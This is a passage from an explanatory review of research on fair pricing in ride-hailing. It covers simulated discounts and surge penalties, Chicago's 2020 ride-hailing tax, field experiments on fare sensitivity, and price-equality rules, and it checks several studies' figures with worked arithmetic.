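| Current fares | 5.07 million | | 0.337 |
| $5 off every trip | 6.62 million | +30.6% | 0.440 |
| FairRide | 6.87 million | +35.6% | 0.457 |
| FixedFairRide, 42% off | 8.14 million | +60.7% | 0.541 |

Relative Rideability is the ratio of rides in disadvantaged areas to rides elsewhere. The simulation leaves the rest of the city unchanged, so the ratio rises by about the same percentage as rides in disadvantaged areas.

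The FairRide result is hard to explain. The rule lowered the fare on about 36 per cent of trips, or 1.81 million, and added 1.80 million rides. If all the new rides were of the kinds that became cheaper, the number of those rides must have doubled. A standard regression also predicts the same average fare as the data it was fitted to, so if it lowers fares on some trips, it raises them on others. The higher fares should have discouraged some passengers, unless the platform kept the old fare wherever it was lower. The rule's design seems to matter little, because models that other researchers had built to price houses, crude oil and cryptocurrencies produced almost the same number of rides.

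### Would the discount pay for itself?

When the platform pays for the discount, FixedFairRide has a second condition: total revenue must not fall. The headline result appears to break it. At 42 per cent off, each ride brings in 58 per cent of its old fare, and there are 1.607 times as many rides:

0.58 × 1.607 = 0.93.

Revenue on these trips therefore falls by about 7 per cent. It would stay the same only if full fares for the new rides averaged 19 per cent more than those for existing rides.

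A discount of 24 per cent does meet the condition. It raises rides by 34.7 per cent and revenue by about 2 per cent. Both results imply about 1.45 per cent more rides for each 1 per cent off the original fare. At that rate, a discount of δ multiplies revenue by

(1 − δ)(1 + 1.45δ),

which stays at or above 1 up to a discount of about 31 per cent. Under the paper's own condition, then, the largest possible gain in rides is about 45 per cent, not 61.

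Saxena and colleagues list the discounts their search chose for minimum fares from $5 to $15. By the same formula, only the two smallest of the eleven discounts, 24 and 30 per cent, would preserve revenue. All eleven match the discount needed to cut an average fare of $20 to $22 to the minimum. This suggests that the search applied the minimum fare but not the revenue condition.

The platform could lose a lot of money even if revenue stays steady. Suppose a passenger pays $20, of which the driver gets $15 and the platform keeps $5. With a 24 per cent discount, the passenger pays $15.20. If the driver still gets $15, the platform keeps 20 cents, and its total share falls by 95 per cent despite the extra rides. With a 42 per cent discount, the platform loses $3.40 on every ride.

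Saxena and colleagues also consider a discount that the government pays for, so that the platform and the driver still receive the full fare. With a 42 per cent discount, the government would spend $8.40 on each $20 ride, including rides that people were already taking. That comes to about $22 for each additional ride the discount generates, more than the full fare.

The reported gains in consumer surplus can't be used to tell who benefits, because the figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the total surplus at current fares as $2.33 million, or 46 cents a trip, but states the average as $36.76. A $5 discount should save existing passengers about $25 million, yet the reported surplus rises by only $0.41 million.

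### Surge penalties for a driverless fleet

The Chicago simulation assumes that a car is available for every new passenger. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates an operator with 850 driverless cars serving 12 areas of southern Manhattan. It bases demand on taxi records from 3 to 9 p.m. on 20 September 2013. Travellers choose between a car and public transport according to price and travel time, and they switch to public transport after waiting six minutes for a car.

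The operator's software learns by trial and error to set fares and reposition empty cars. It can set fares up to twice their historical level, but the regulator charges a penalty for every offer above 120 per cent of the historical fare. At the highest penalty level, an offer at 130 per cent costs the operator $1, whether or not the traveller accepts.

| Outcome | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
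| Travellers offered more than 120% of the historical fare | 22% | 1% |
| Average fare, relative to the historical fare | 109% | 102% |
| Operator's profit after penalties | $129,500 | $126,500 |
| Passengers served | 16,157 | 16,609 |
| Passengers who gave up waiting | 309 | 667 |
| Average wait | 0.51 minutes | 0.63 minutes |

Profit fell by 2.3 per cent and rides rose by 2.8 per cent. The operator paid only $28 in penalties, so nearly all of its loss came from charging less. Travellers gained the equivalent of $6,700 in fares and time combined, more than twice what the operator lost. The car service's market share rose from 73 to 77 per cent, while availability fell from about 98 to 96 per cent.

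These averages combine different results for the afternoon and the evening. In the afternoon many cars were idle, and travellers got lower fares with little extra waiting. By 7 p.m. the fleet was 97 per cent busy. Without the high fares that had turned some people away, more people queued for the same cars. Travellers were worse off during the peak in several areas, often ones that were already badly served. A limit on surges can therefore help passengers on average while widening the gap between neighbourhoods.

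The penalty cost little revenue, partly because surge offers without it averaged 127 per cent of the historical fare, only 7 points above the limit. Travellers could also take a bus or subway for $2.50, which restrained what the operator could charge. Where public transport is poor, an operator would probably set higher surges and lose more from a limit.

Some of the measured loss also comes from how the software was trained. At half the highest penalty level, an operator trained under penalties earned $127,000, compared with $127,600 for one trained without penalties and then charged them. Kügler and colleagues suspect that heavy penalties early in training made the first operator too cautious.

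The simulations also included a penalty for poor access. The operator pays when it serves less than 60 per cent of all travellers leaving an area. That total includes travellers who choose public transport, so the operator cannot reach the target by pricing people out. Without the penalty, it served 73 per cent on average, but 26 per cent of areas fell short of the target. With the highest fixed penalty, it served 81 per cent on average, and 16 per cent of areas fell short. Profit fell by about 1 per cent before penalties and by 8.6 per cent after the operator paid $9,710 in penalties, which a city could spend on transport.

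Many areas still missed the target in the evening, when there were no spare cars to send. In a version where the regulator's software adjusts the penalty every hour, the software learned to lower it in the evening because higher penalties no longer improved service. A larger fleet improved service more. Under one of these adjustable penalties, increasing the fleet from 850 to 1,250 cars cut the share of areas below the target from 19 to 9 per cent. Profit also rose, but the model doesn't include any cost for idle cars, and a real operator would have to buy the extra 400.

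### Fair pay for drivers in New York

A pricing system can be fair to drivers without being fair to passengers. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) used a model of New York's taxi market to train software that sets fares, assigns taxis to passengers and moves empty taxis. The goal was a high sum of the platform's fees and a score based on drivers' earnings. The score gives the lowest earner the most weight and each higher earner half the weight of the one before. If three drivers earn $10, $20 and $30, their average is $20 but the score is $15.71.

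Tu and colleagues prove that if all drivers are alike, the platform can ignore this score when it plans. It can choose the fares and taxi movements that maximise its own fees plus average driver pay, and then decide at random which taxi makes which trip. In the example, each driver would expect to earn $20 and the score would rise to $20, with no change for passengers or the platform. Fairness among identical drivers therefore costs nothing in this model. The proof does not apply to neighbourhoods, because a platform cannot randomly reassign their incomes or their distance from the city centre.

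In simulations with 15 zones and 60 to 300 taxis, the software scored 19 to 26 per cent higher than a method that assigns taxis one step at a time. Both methods learned prices, and neither aimed only to maximise revenue, so the difference reflects better planning, not fairness. A higher score also does not mean that more people ride. With 300 taxis, a simpler neural network scored 24 per cent lower but served 14 per cent more passengers, because its prices averaged 0.76 times the base rate instead of 1.38 times.

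A smaller simulation of four zones in Midtown comes closer to measuring the cost of equal prices. With one fixed multiplier on every route all day, drivers earned on average 1 to 5 per cent less than with a separate multiplier for each route. But a single multiplier that could change over time did slightly worse than the fixed one. The software could have matched the fixed result by never changing the multiplier, so it had not found the best prices. Differences of a few per cent between such policies may reflect imperfect learning.

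### Synthetic markets

Some simulations use no trip records. *FairRide* (Gujral, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which shares only its name with the Chicago discount rule, sets fares by the Owen value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain. Each participant receives the average amount they add on joining, taken over all orders of arrival in which members of the same group arrive together. In the simplest case, a passenger values a trip at $20 and the driver's cost is $12. Neither can create the $8 gain alone, so they split it equally and the fare is $16.

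Gujral and colleagues compared their method with an Uber-style surge formula in ten invented urban, suburban and rural zones. A version that smooths fares over time reduced the incidence of extreme surges to below 8 per cent. The improvement is statistically significant within the simulation, but this does not show that real passengers would behave like the simulated ones. In Kügler and colleagues' simulation, more people gave up on getting a car when there were fewer surges, so the frequency of surges is an incomplete measure of fairness.

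*Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing*, the 2024 paper on firms that weigh fairness against profit, also simulated a regulator that learns to set taxes. The regulator taxes each firm according to the gap between its two customer groups' probabilities of buying, returns the money to customers as subsidies and decides how much each group gets. Its goal is to maximise

profit × (1 − gap).

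A firm with a profit of 100 and a gap of 0.4 scores 60, while one with a profit of 80 and a gap of 0.1 scores 72.

When the regulator could keep revising its taxes, the score was 13 per cent higher than when the firms tried to maximise it. The comparison favours the regulator, which could subsidise purchases while the firms could not. The score also leaves out consumer surplus, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that customers are better off.

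### Matching and repositioning

A platform can also improve access without changing fares, by changing whom it serves first or where it sends empty cars. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, changed the score that matching software uses to assign passengers to cars. If the software serves 80 per cent of requests on the average route but 60 per cent on a particular one, requests on that route get a bonus proportional to the 20-point shortfall. Ben-Gal and Tzur, in *Data-Driven Policies for the Online Ride-Hailing Problem with Fairness*, also use assignment to reduce refusals far from central areas.

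Kumar and colleagues simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan and combined the bonus with a similar one for low-earning drivers. Of 175 combinations, 15 increased the number of requests served and improved all four measures of fairness to passengers and drivers. All 15 used small bonuses. Because they are the best of many trials, some may not do as well on another day.

In *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed where empty cars wait. Their method gives some areas extra weight and discourages forecasts that overestimate demand, which would send cars to places that don't need them. In a Manhattan simulation, it reduced the spread of waiting times between zones by 6.5 per cent, from 22.5 to 21.1 seconds, and the average wait by 0.5 per cent, from 89.8 to 89.4 seconds. Their fairest version reduced the spread by 8.4 per cent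 but lengthened the average wait by 0.7 per cent.

Matching and repositioning help people who accept the fare but cannot get a car, and they cost a platform little when it has spare cars. They do not help people who cannot afford the fare. A discount does, but when cars are scarce it mainly lengthens the queue. A platform can combine the two approaches. Under Kügler and colleagues' highest penalty for poor access, the operator cut its average fare from 108 to 98 per cent of the historical level and made 8 per cent more repositioning trips. None of these methods adds cars, so during a peak they can only move a shortage from one neighbourhood to another.

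### How the assumptions drive the results

The table summarises the simulations. A dash marks a missing or non-comparable figure.

| Study | Data | Lever | Measure of fairness | Revenue or profit | Rides or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues, FairRide | Chicago trips, 2021 | Variable discount | Relative Rideability | — | +36% rides in disadvantaged areas |
| Saxena and colleagues, FixedFairRide | Chicago trips, 2021 | 42% discount | Relative Rideability | About −7% revenue on these trips | +61% rides in disadvantaged areas |
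| Kügler and colleagues, surge penalty | Manhattan taxi trips, 2013 | Penalty on high fares | Share of travellers offered high fares | −2.3% profit | +2.8% rides; twice as many people gave up waiting |
| Kügler and colleagues, access penalty | Manhattan taxi trips, 2013 | Penalty on poor access | Share of areas below 60% access | −8.6% profit; about −1% before penalties | +3.1% rides |
| Tu and colleagues | New York taxi trips | Fares, matching and repositioning | Equality of driver earnings | 1–5% lower driver earnings with one fixed multiplier | — |
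| Gujral and colleagues | Ten synthetic zones | Owen-value fares | Frequency of extreme surges | — | — |
| *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* | Synthetic market, two groups | Taxes and subsidies | Gap in probability of buying | — | — |
| Kumar and colleagues | Manhattan taxi trips | Matching bonus | Equality of service between routes | — | More requests served in some settings |
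| Guo and colleagues | Manhattan ride-hailing trips | Repositioning | Spread of waiting times | — | −0.5% average wait |

The assumed response to price can decide whether a discount pays for itself. Tu and colleagues assume that a multiplier of *m* scales requests by e^(−0.51(*m* − 1)), with a coefficient they take from the 2016 Uber study. Saxena and colleagues took their method from the same study, but their results imply a much stronger response. If passengers responded to the whole fare as in Tu and colleagues' formula, the Chicago discounts would look far less attractive:

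| Discount | Rides, response implied by Saxena and colleagues | Revenue | Rides, Tu and colleagues' formula | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | +35% | +2% | +13% | −14% |
| 42% | +61% | −7% | +24% | −28% |

With the weaker response, a 61 per cent increase in rides would take a discount of about 93 per cent.

The supply of cars can matter as much as the response to price. Suppose the 42 per cent discount in Chicago produced 61 per cent more requests, but drivers could cover only 20 per cent more rides. A quarter of all requests would fail, and revenue on these trips would fall by 30 per cent instead of 7. If the extra drivers came from other parts of the city, passengers there would find fewer cars. That shortage would also raise Relative Rideability, although it would benefit nobody.

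Tu and colleagues' software adjusts its prices to the size of the fleet, and charged on average 3.04 times the base rate with 60 taxis and 1.38 times with 300. By their formula, a multiplier of 3.04 on every trip would turn away about 65 per cent of the people who would ride at the base rate. A rule that held fares down would cost such a platform far more when taxis were scarce.

Drivers cannot choose whether to work in any of these simulations. In Kügler and colleagues' simulation, cars go wherever the operator sends them and stay on the road when fares fall. Human drivers might not, so the simulation may understate how much a limit on surge pricing would lengthen waits in an ordinary ride-hailing service.

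## Evidence from taxes, discounts and field experiments

On 6 January 2020, Chicago raised its tax on most ride-hailing trips, which changed the cost of riding across the city on a single day. Researchers can use changes like this, along with randomised discounts and pricing experiments, to measure how fares and ridership respond, which they have to assume in simulations. None of the studies described here tested a fairness rule on a platform against the platform's usual fares, so each measures only part of what such a rule would do.

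### Chicago's ride-hailing tax

The city wanted to reduce traffic and raise money. Collison (2024), in *The Impact of Ride-Sharing Taxes*, sets out the new rates. The downtown rates apply on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

| Trip | Tax before | Tax after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, to or from downtown | $0.72 | $3.00 | +$2.28 |
| Solo, elsewhere | $0.72 | $1.25 | +$0.53 |
| Shared, to or from downtown | $0.72 | $1.25 | +$0.53 |
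| Shared, elsewhere | $0.72 | $0.65 | −$0.07 |

Before the tax took effect, Streetsblog (2019) argued that most riders on the South and West Sides, where many of the city's Black and Hispanic residents live, would pay less. A city study had found that most trips requested there were shared and that 90 per cent of them did not involve downtown. But the saving was only 7 cents, and many people there rode alone. Collison's data contain about 21,000 shared trips a day citywide, while the data in Leccese's *Taxing Ride-sharing* (2024) contain about 18,000 solo trips a day just from predominantly Black areas. Fares for shared rides also rose in Chicago, and a Reuters analysis linked the increase to lower ridership, according to Vice's *UberPool Fare Hikes Hit Low-Income Neighborhoods in Chicago Hardest, Analysis Shows*.

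Leccese measured how much of the tax passengers paid on solo trips. Ride-hailing fares usually rise after the New Year holidays, so simply comparing December with January would mix this seasonal rise with the effect of the tax. Leccese estimated the jump in fares on 6 January 2020, using 29 weekdays on each side, and subtracted the jump at the same point in January 2019. For example, if fares jumped by $1.50 in 2020 and by 60 cents in 2019, the estimated effect of the tax would be 90 cents. Leccese also adjusted for trip length and weather.

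The method relies on a single earlier year, which was not entirely typical because Chicago had extreme cold in late January 2019. Leccese's adjustment for temperature may not remove all of the cold's effect.

The study assigns each of Chicago's 77 community areas to a racial group if that group makes up at least 60 per cent of its residents. It treats the Loop, the central business district, as a separate category.

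| Largest group in the area where the trip starts | Price rise, all solo trips | Share of tax increase passed on | Price rise, trips to the Loop | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $1.28 | 166% | $2.17 | 95% |
| Black | $0.98 | 162% | $2.44 | 107% |
| Hispanic | $0.90 | 142% | $2.13 | 93% |
| White | $0.81 | 106% | $1.99 | 87% |

The figure for Asian areas is based on about a twentieth as many trips as the one for Black areas, so the gap between Black and White areas is better established. An earlier version of the study, *Do Minorities Pay More for Congestion Taxes?* (Leccese, 2022), used stricter thresholds for each group and found a similar gap, with prices rising by 97 cents in Black areas and 75 cents in White ones.

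The average tax increase, calculated by dividing each price rise by the share of the tax passed on to passengers, was about 60 cents a trip in Black areas and 77 cents in White areas, where more trips went downtown. Prices per trip rose more for passengers from Black areas, even though the tax on their trips rose less.

A share above 100 per cent means that fares rose by more than the tax, so drivers and platforms together received more per ride than before. In the earlier model of a single seller with linear demand, the platform passes on only half of any tax or subsidy. According to Collison, the real share is higher partly because platforms add the tax to the passenger's bill as a separate charge, so the passenger pays all of it unless the platform also cuts the fare. If subsidies worked the same way, a city that used charges and subsidies to narrow a gap between neighbourhoods could move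 fares about twice as far as the linear model predicts.

Leccese also estimates how drivers and platforms divided the extra money, assuming that platforms keep 23.35 per cent of each fare after tax. The British trip records described earlier show that a platform's share can vary widely from trip to trip, so this estimate is less certain than the estimated change in what passengers paid.

### Why trips fell

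Leccese suggests that platforms could raise fares more in Black areas because residents there had fewer other ways to travel. Each additional L train station per square mile was associated with a price increase about 29 cents smaller on trips to the Loop. Areas where more households owned a car also tended to have smaller increases.

The estimates for trips between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. suggest that passengers in Black areas were willing to give up their rides. If a lack of alternatives were the whole explanation, they should have been reluctant to do so. The table gives the estimates as percentages, with an asterisk where the p-value for the change in trips is above 0.05.

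| Destination | Black areas: price | Black areas: trips | White areas: price | White areas: trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Loop | +15% | −17% | +15% | −3%* |
| Other employment centres | +8% | −12% | +9% | −8%* |
| Elsewhere | +7% | −12% | +5% | −6%* |

Each 1 per cent increase in price was associated with a fall in solo trips of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent in Black areas and 0.2 to 1.3 per cent in White areas.

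Two other explanations would fit both the high fares and the lost trips. Drivers may have moved away from Black areas, which would have left fewer cars there and raised fares. Or passengers may have switched to shared rides, on which the tax had fallen slightly outside downtown. A shift in drivers would mean a loss of access, while a switch to shared rides would mostly be a change of service. Leccese had no data on individual drivers and left out shared rides, and so could not tell the two explanations apart.

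Leccese's conclusion that the tax reduced trips only from Black and Hispanic areas is too strong. All six estimates for White areas are also negative, and one of them, a 9 per cent fall in morning trips to employment centres outside the Loop, is statistically significant. A significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another do not show that the groups responded differently. If one treats the estimates as independent, the gap between Black and White areas is clearly larger than chance would explain for only one of the six kinds of trip, the daytime and evening trips to the Loop.

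Collison compared December and January with the same months a year earlier and found that some passengers switched to shared rides or taxis. In the areas with the downtown surcharge, the proportion of ride-hailing trips that were shared rose by 1.1 per cent, and taxis' share of all taxi and ride-hailing trips rose by 1.4 per cent. Other passengers stopped using either service. Traffic did not speed up, which Collison attributes to drivers who stayed on the road without passengers.

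Collison uses a model of how people choose between these services to estimate that the tax cost riders about $200,000 a day, or roughly 90 cents for every ride-hailing trip in the data. Most of that cost fell during the evening commute. Platforms and drivers also lost, but the city's extra revenue exceeded the combined losses. The effect on poorer neighbourhoods therefore depends partly on where the city spends the money, which neither study measures.

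### Rich areas or poor ones?

A different grouping of the same trips could make rich neighbourhoods look worst affected. Suppose half of the trips from a rich area near the centre go downtown, compared with a tenth of those from a poorer area further out:

| | Rich area | Poorer area |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise, downtown trips | $2.00 | $2.40 |
| Price rise, other trips | $0.60 | $0.90 |
| Portion of trips that go downtown | 50% | 10% |
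| Average price rise | $1.30 | $1.05 |

Prices rise more in the poorer area on both kinds of trip, but the average rise is larger in the rich area because more of its trips incur the high tax. Residents of the rich area therefore pay more extra per trip on average, even though platforms add more to a given tax in the poorer area.

Leccese's grouping leaves out many of the trips that could produce such a reversal. More than two thirds of the solo trips in the 2024 study's sample started in areas outside the four racial groups. The averages for all trips also exclude rides to the Near North Side and the Near West Side, which border the Loop, because the surcharge zone covers only part of each.

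In Leccese's results, price rises also followed a different pattern by income than by race. Among areas with similar access to trains and cars, prices for trips to the Loop rose about 8 cents more for each additional $10,000 in median income. On other trips, the price rise did not clearly vary with income. Black and Hispanic areas of Chicago tend to have lower incomes, but ranking areas by race can still give a different order from ranking them by income.

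Leccese's sample ends in February 2020, before the pandemic disrupted travel. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, whom Leccese cites, found that prices took about two months to settle after Uber raised its fares. Drivers had less time than that to respond to the Chicago tax before the sample ended, so the gap between neighbourhoods might have narrowed or widened later.

### How riders respond to lower fares

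A tax shows what happens when fares rise, but a fairness rule may require a platform to lower them. Two studies done with Uber's cooperation give very different estimates of how many more people would ride if fares fell.

The 2016 study by Peter Cohen and four co-authors, based on Uber's rounding of surge levels, implies a price elasticity of about −0.5. At that elasticity, halving every fare would increase rides by about 41 per cent and cut revenue by 29 per cent. The estimate covers only people who have already opened the app and want a ride now, so it leaves out the extra rides people would take if lasting low fares led them to open the app more often or sell a car.

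Christensen and Osman tested a longer-lasting discount in a randomised trial in Cairo, giving some Uber riders lower fares for about three months. Those who paid half price more than quadrupled their use of Uber. Four times as much travel at half the price would double the revenue from these riders, so the discount that loses money in the first study raises revenue in this one. The response was stronger among women, who felt less safe on public transport. A fare cut could therefore narrow the mobility gap between men and women even if it applied equally to both.

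A discount for a whole neighbourhood would probably have a smaller effect than the one in Cairo. A few riders with discounts can travel four times as much without causing a shortage of drivers, but if everyone in a district did so, many requests would fail unless more drivers came. Incomes and public transport in Cairo also differ from those in Chicago or London.

As with the simulated discounts in Chicago, higher revenue does not guarantee higher profit. If a platform normally kept a quarter of the fare and did not cut drivers' pay, it would lose money on every half-price ride, and extra rides would add to the loss. To avoid this, drivers would have to accept less per trip or someone else would have to pay for the discount.

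The Cairo trial is also an imperfect guide to discount schemes for low-income residents, because its participants already used Uber. A city that wants to help people who rarely ride would need to know how many of them would start. A lower fare alone would not help those who have no smartphone or bank card. Higher charges do seem to matter to people who already ride. From Common Ground's *Would a $1 rideshare fee affect wealthier or working-class Philadelphians more?* cites a 2023 study of the Chicago tax by MIT researchers as evidence that low-income riders are sensitive to extra fees. Hall (2026), in a review of ride-hailing research, lists taxation and integration with public transit among the areas with important open policy questions.

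### Who gains from surge pricing

A rule that required the same fare at all times would end surge pricing. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimates the effects of such a change by comparing surge pricing with a uniform price whose overall level Uber chooses. The study uses Uber's data from Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber was the city's only ride-hailing platform. It models when riders open the app and request a trip, when drivers work and where they go, and how long each match takes.

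Castillo finds that surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15 per cent of gross revenue. Riders at every income level gain, while drivers as a whole lose slightly and Uber's current profits fall slightly. These results are evidence against the view that surge pricing mainly transfers money from poor riders to the platform. When a uniform price is too low for a busy hour, cars spend more time driving to distant passengers and everyone waits longer. When it is too high for a quiet hour, people skip rides that idle drivers could have provided.

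The gain is small compared with the welfare loss of about a third that Elmachtoub and Kim calculated for equal fares per mile in Manhattan. But a platform that removes surges can still charge more for slow trips than for fast ones, which equal fares per mile would prevent. Castillo's result is also an average for one city, so a neighbourhood could gain from a uniform price even if riders as a whole lost.

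Surge pricing may be worth keeping only when cars are scarce. *Market Formation, Pricing, and Revenue Sharing in Ride Hailing Services* estimates how customers and drivers respond to prices on China's largest ride-hailing platform. It finds that, overall, surge pricing benefits customers, drivers and the platform, but that it can hurt customers and the platform outside peak hours. Limiting surges only in off-peak hours might therefore cost nothing, although it would do little for people who travel in peak hours.

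A study of drivers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen found that surge pricing reduced the earnings of full-time drivers but helped part-time drivers, who could choose the best hours, according to the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*. If full-time drivers quit as a result, passengers would have fewer cars when part-timers aren't working.

Platforms can also vary fares according to what each passenger is likely to accept. Researchers studied this on Liftago, a European platform where passengers choose between offers that differ in price and waiting time. Those choices reveal how much each passenger would pay to wait a minute less. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports what their model predicts if the platform uses this information:

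| Change from uniform pricing | Prices based on sensitivity to price and waiting | Prices based on sensitivity to waiting only |
|---|---|---|
| Platform profit | About +8% | About +1% |
| Drivers' profit | +13% | — |
| Consumer surplus | −2% to −3% | No change |

A ban on personalised pricing would cost the platform about 7 per cent of its profit and raise consumer surplus slightly, but it would leave 62.5 per cent of riders worse off. The riders who gain would be those who don't mind paying more for a shorter wait. If they are also richer, the ban would mainly help the riders who need it least.

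### Experiments with equal and unequal prices

Outside ride-hailing, companies have randomised their prices and measured who bought. Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* describes two such experiments at a large digital firm. The researchers first offered customers random prices and used the results to estimate demand. They then tested the predictions from those estimates on new customers.

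For every $100 of profit at the firm's original price, the best single price would earn $155 and personalised prices about $185. Requiring equal prices would therefore cost the firm about 16 per cent of the profit it could make from personalised ones. That is not far from the 20 per cent in the two-neighbourhood example. Customer surplus was slightly lower with personalised prices, according to Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?*

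Theoretical studies measure the cost of fairness against the most profitable prices, but this firm's price was far from those. It could have adopted an equal-price rule and still earned 55 per cent more than before by improving its single price (the first step, from $100 to $155). A company's accounts could therefore show a gain after it adopts a rule, even if the rule itself had a cost. In the vaccine study described earlier, by contrast, correcting a seller's mistakes added almost nothing to profit, because the estimated prices were already close to the best ones.

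Charging all customers the same price barely reduces revenue when they would have been charged similar prices anyway. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which an airline varied its prices for passengers who bought early and late. The results suggested that the most profitable prices for the two groups would differ little, if at all, so a rule requiring one price for both would barely have changed revenue.

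Dubé and Misra's experiments are better evidence about demand than trip records, because the researchers set prices at random and saw who refused them. But the experiments were on a digital service, which can supply one more customer at little cost and without making others wait. A ride-hailing platform that equalised its fares would also change where cars were available, and these experiments cannot measure that effect.

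### Rules that companies have had to follow

Since January 2022, a UK price-fairness rule has barred motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and raise those prices at each renewal, a practice known as price walking.

*Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) examines insurers' prices and customers' choices around the change. Introductory discounts fell for customers who were unlikely to shop around later, as expected if insurers could no longer recover the discount at renewal. But insurers also introduced more products and divided their customers among them. A rule that compares prices for the same product is weaker if a company can create a new product for each group of customers.

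A ride-hailing platform could respond in the same way, since it already sells several types of ride. Under an equal-price rule for its standard service, it could promote a cheaper service with longer waits in one district and steer passengers towards a premium service in another. Residents of the two districts would then typically pay different fares, even if each service had the same price in both. A regulator would have to compare the districts' average fares for similar trips across all services, as well as the price of each service.

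Lyft guaranteed drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) treats this change as a natural experiment and finds that drivers gained without reducing the platform's earnings or worsening service for riders. One reason may be that better pay kept more drivers on the app. The guarantee protects drivers rather than neighbourhoods, but it shows that limiting how a platform divides its fares need not reduce its earnings.

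Quan and co-authors studied price gaps more directly in a 2026 field experiment, in which regulation reduced price discrimination. But a smaller gap can leave poorer customers worse off, as it did in the two-neighbourhood example.

There is less evidence about limits on surges. None of these studies evaluates the caps in India or the Philippines, so estimates of how a limit affects waiting times and service come from simulations such as Kügler and colleagues'. In their simulation of an unregulated Manhattan market, 60 to 75 per cent of travellers in four areas faced surge prices in the last hour of the evening peak. A cap affects the most passengers in the hours when cars are scarcest.

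### What a direct test would need

A platform could test a fairness rule by applying it to some customers and not others. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested a rule on personal data in a similar way. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports the experiment, which used a random subset of 555,800 customers and concerned recommendations rather than prices.

Assigning lower fares to individual riders at random would not work as well, because riders share the same cars. If half the riders in a neighbourhood got a lower fare and requested more rides, the other half would wait longer. Comparing the two halves would then exaggerate the benefit of the lower fare.

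Choosing whole neighbourhoods reduces this problem but does not remove it, since drivers can cross the boundary. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 rides a day, and a rule in one draws enough drivers from the other to move 10 rides. The first now has 110 rides and the second has 90, so simply comparing them would suggest that the rule added 20 rides, even though the city's total has not changed.

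A platform could avoid this by switching the rule on and off for a whole city, for example in alternate weeks, and comparing all requests, including those that ended without a ride. Short periods would give more comparisons but would miss slow responses, such as drivers changing their hours or residents returning to an app they had given up on. If those responses take about two months, as prices did after Uber's fare increase, weekly switching would measure only the first effects. To measure later effects, the platform would need to keep the rule in place for several months in some cities and compare them with similar cities that had never adopted it.
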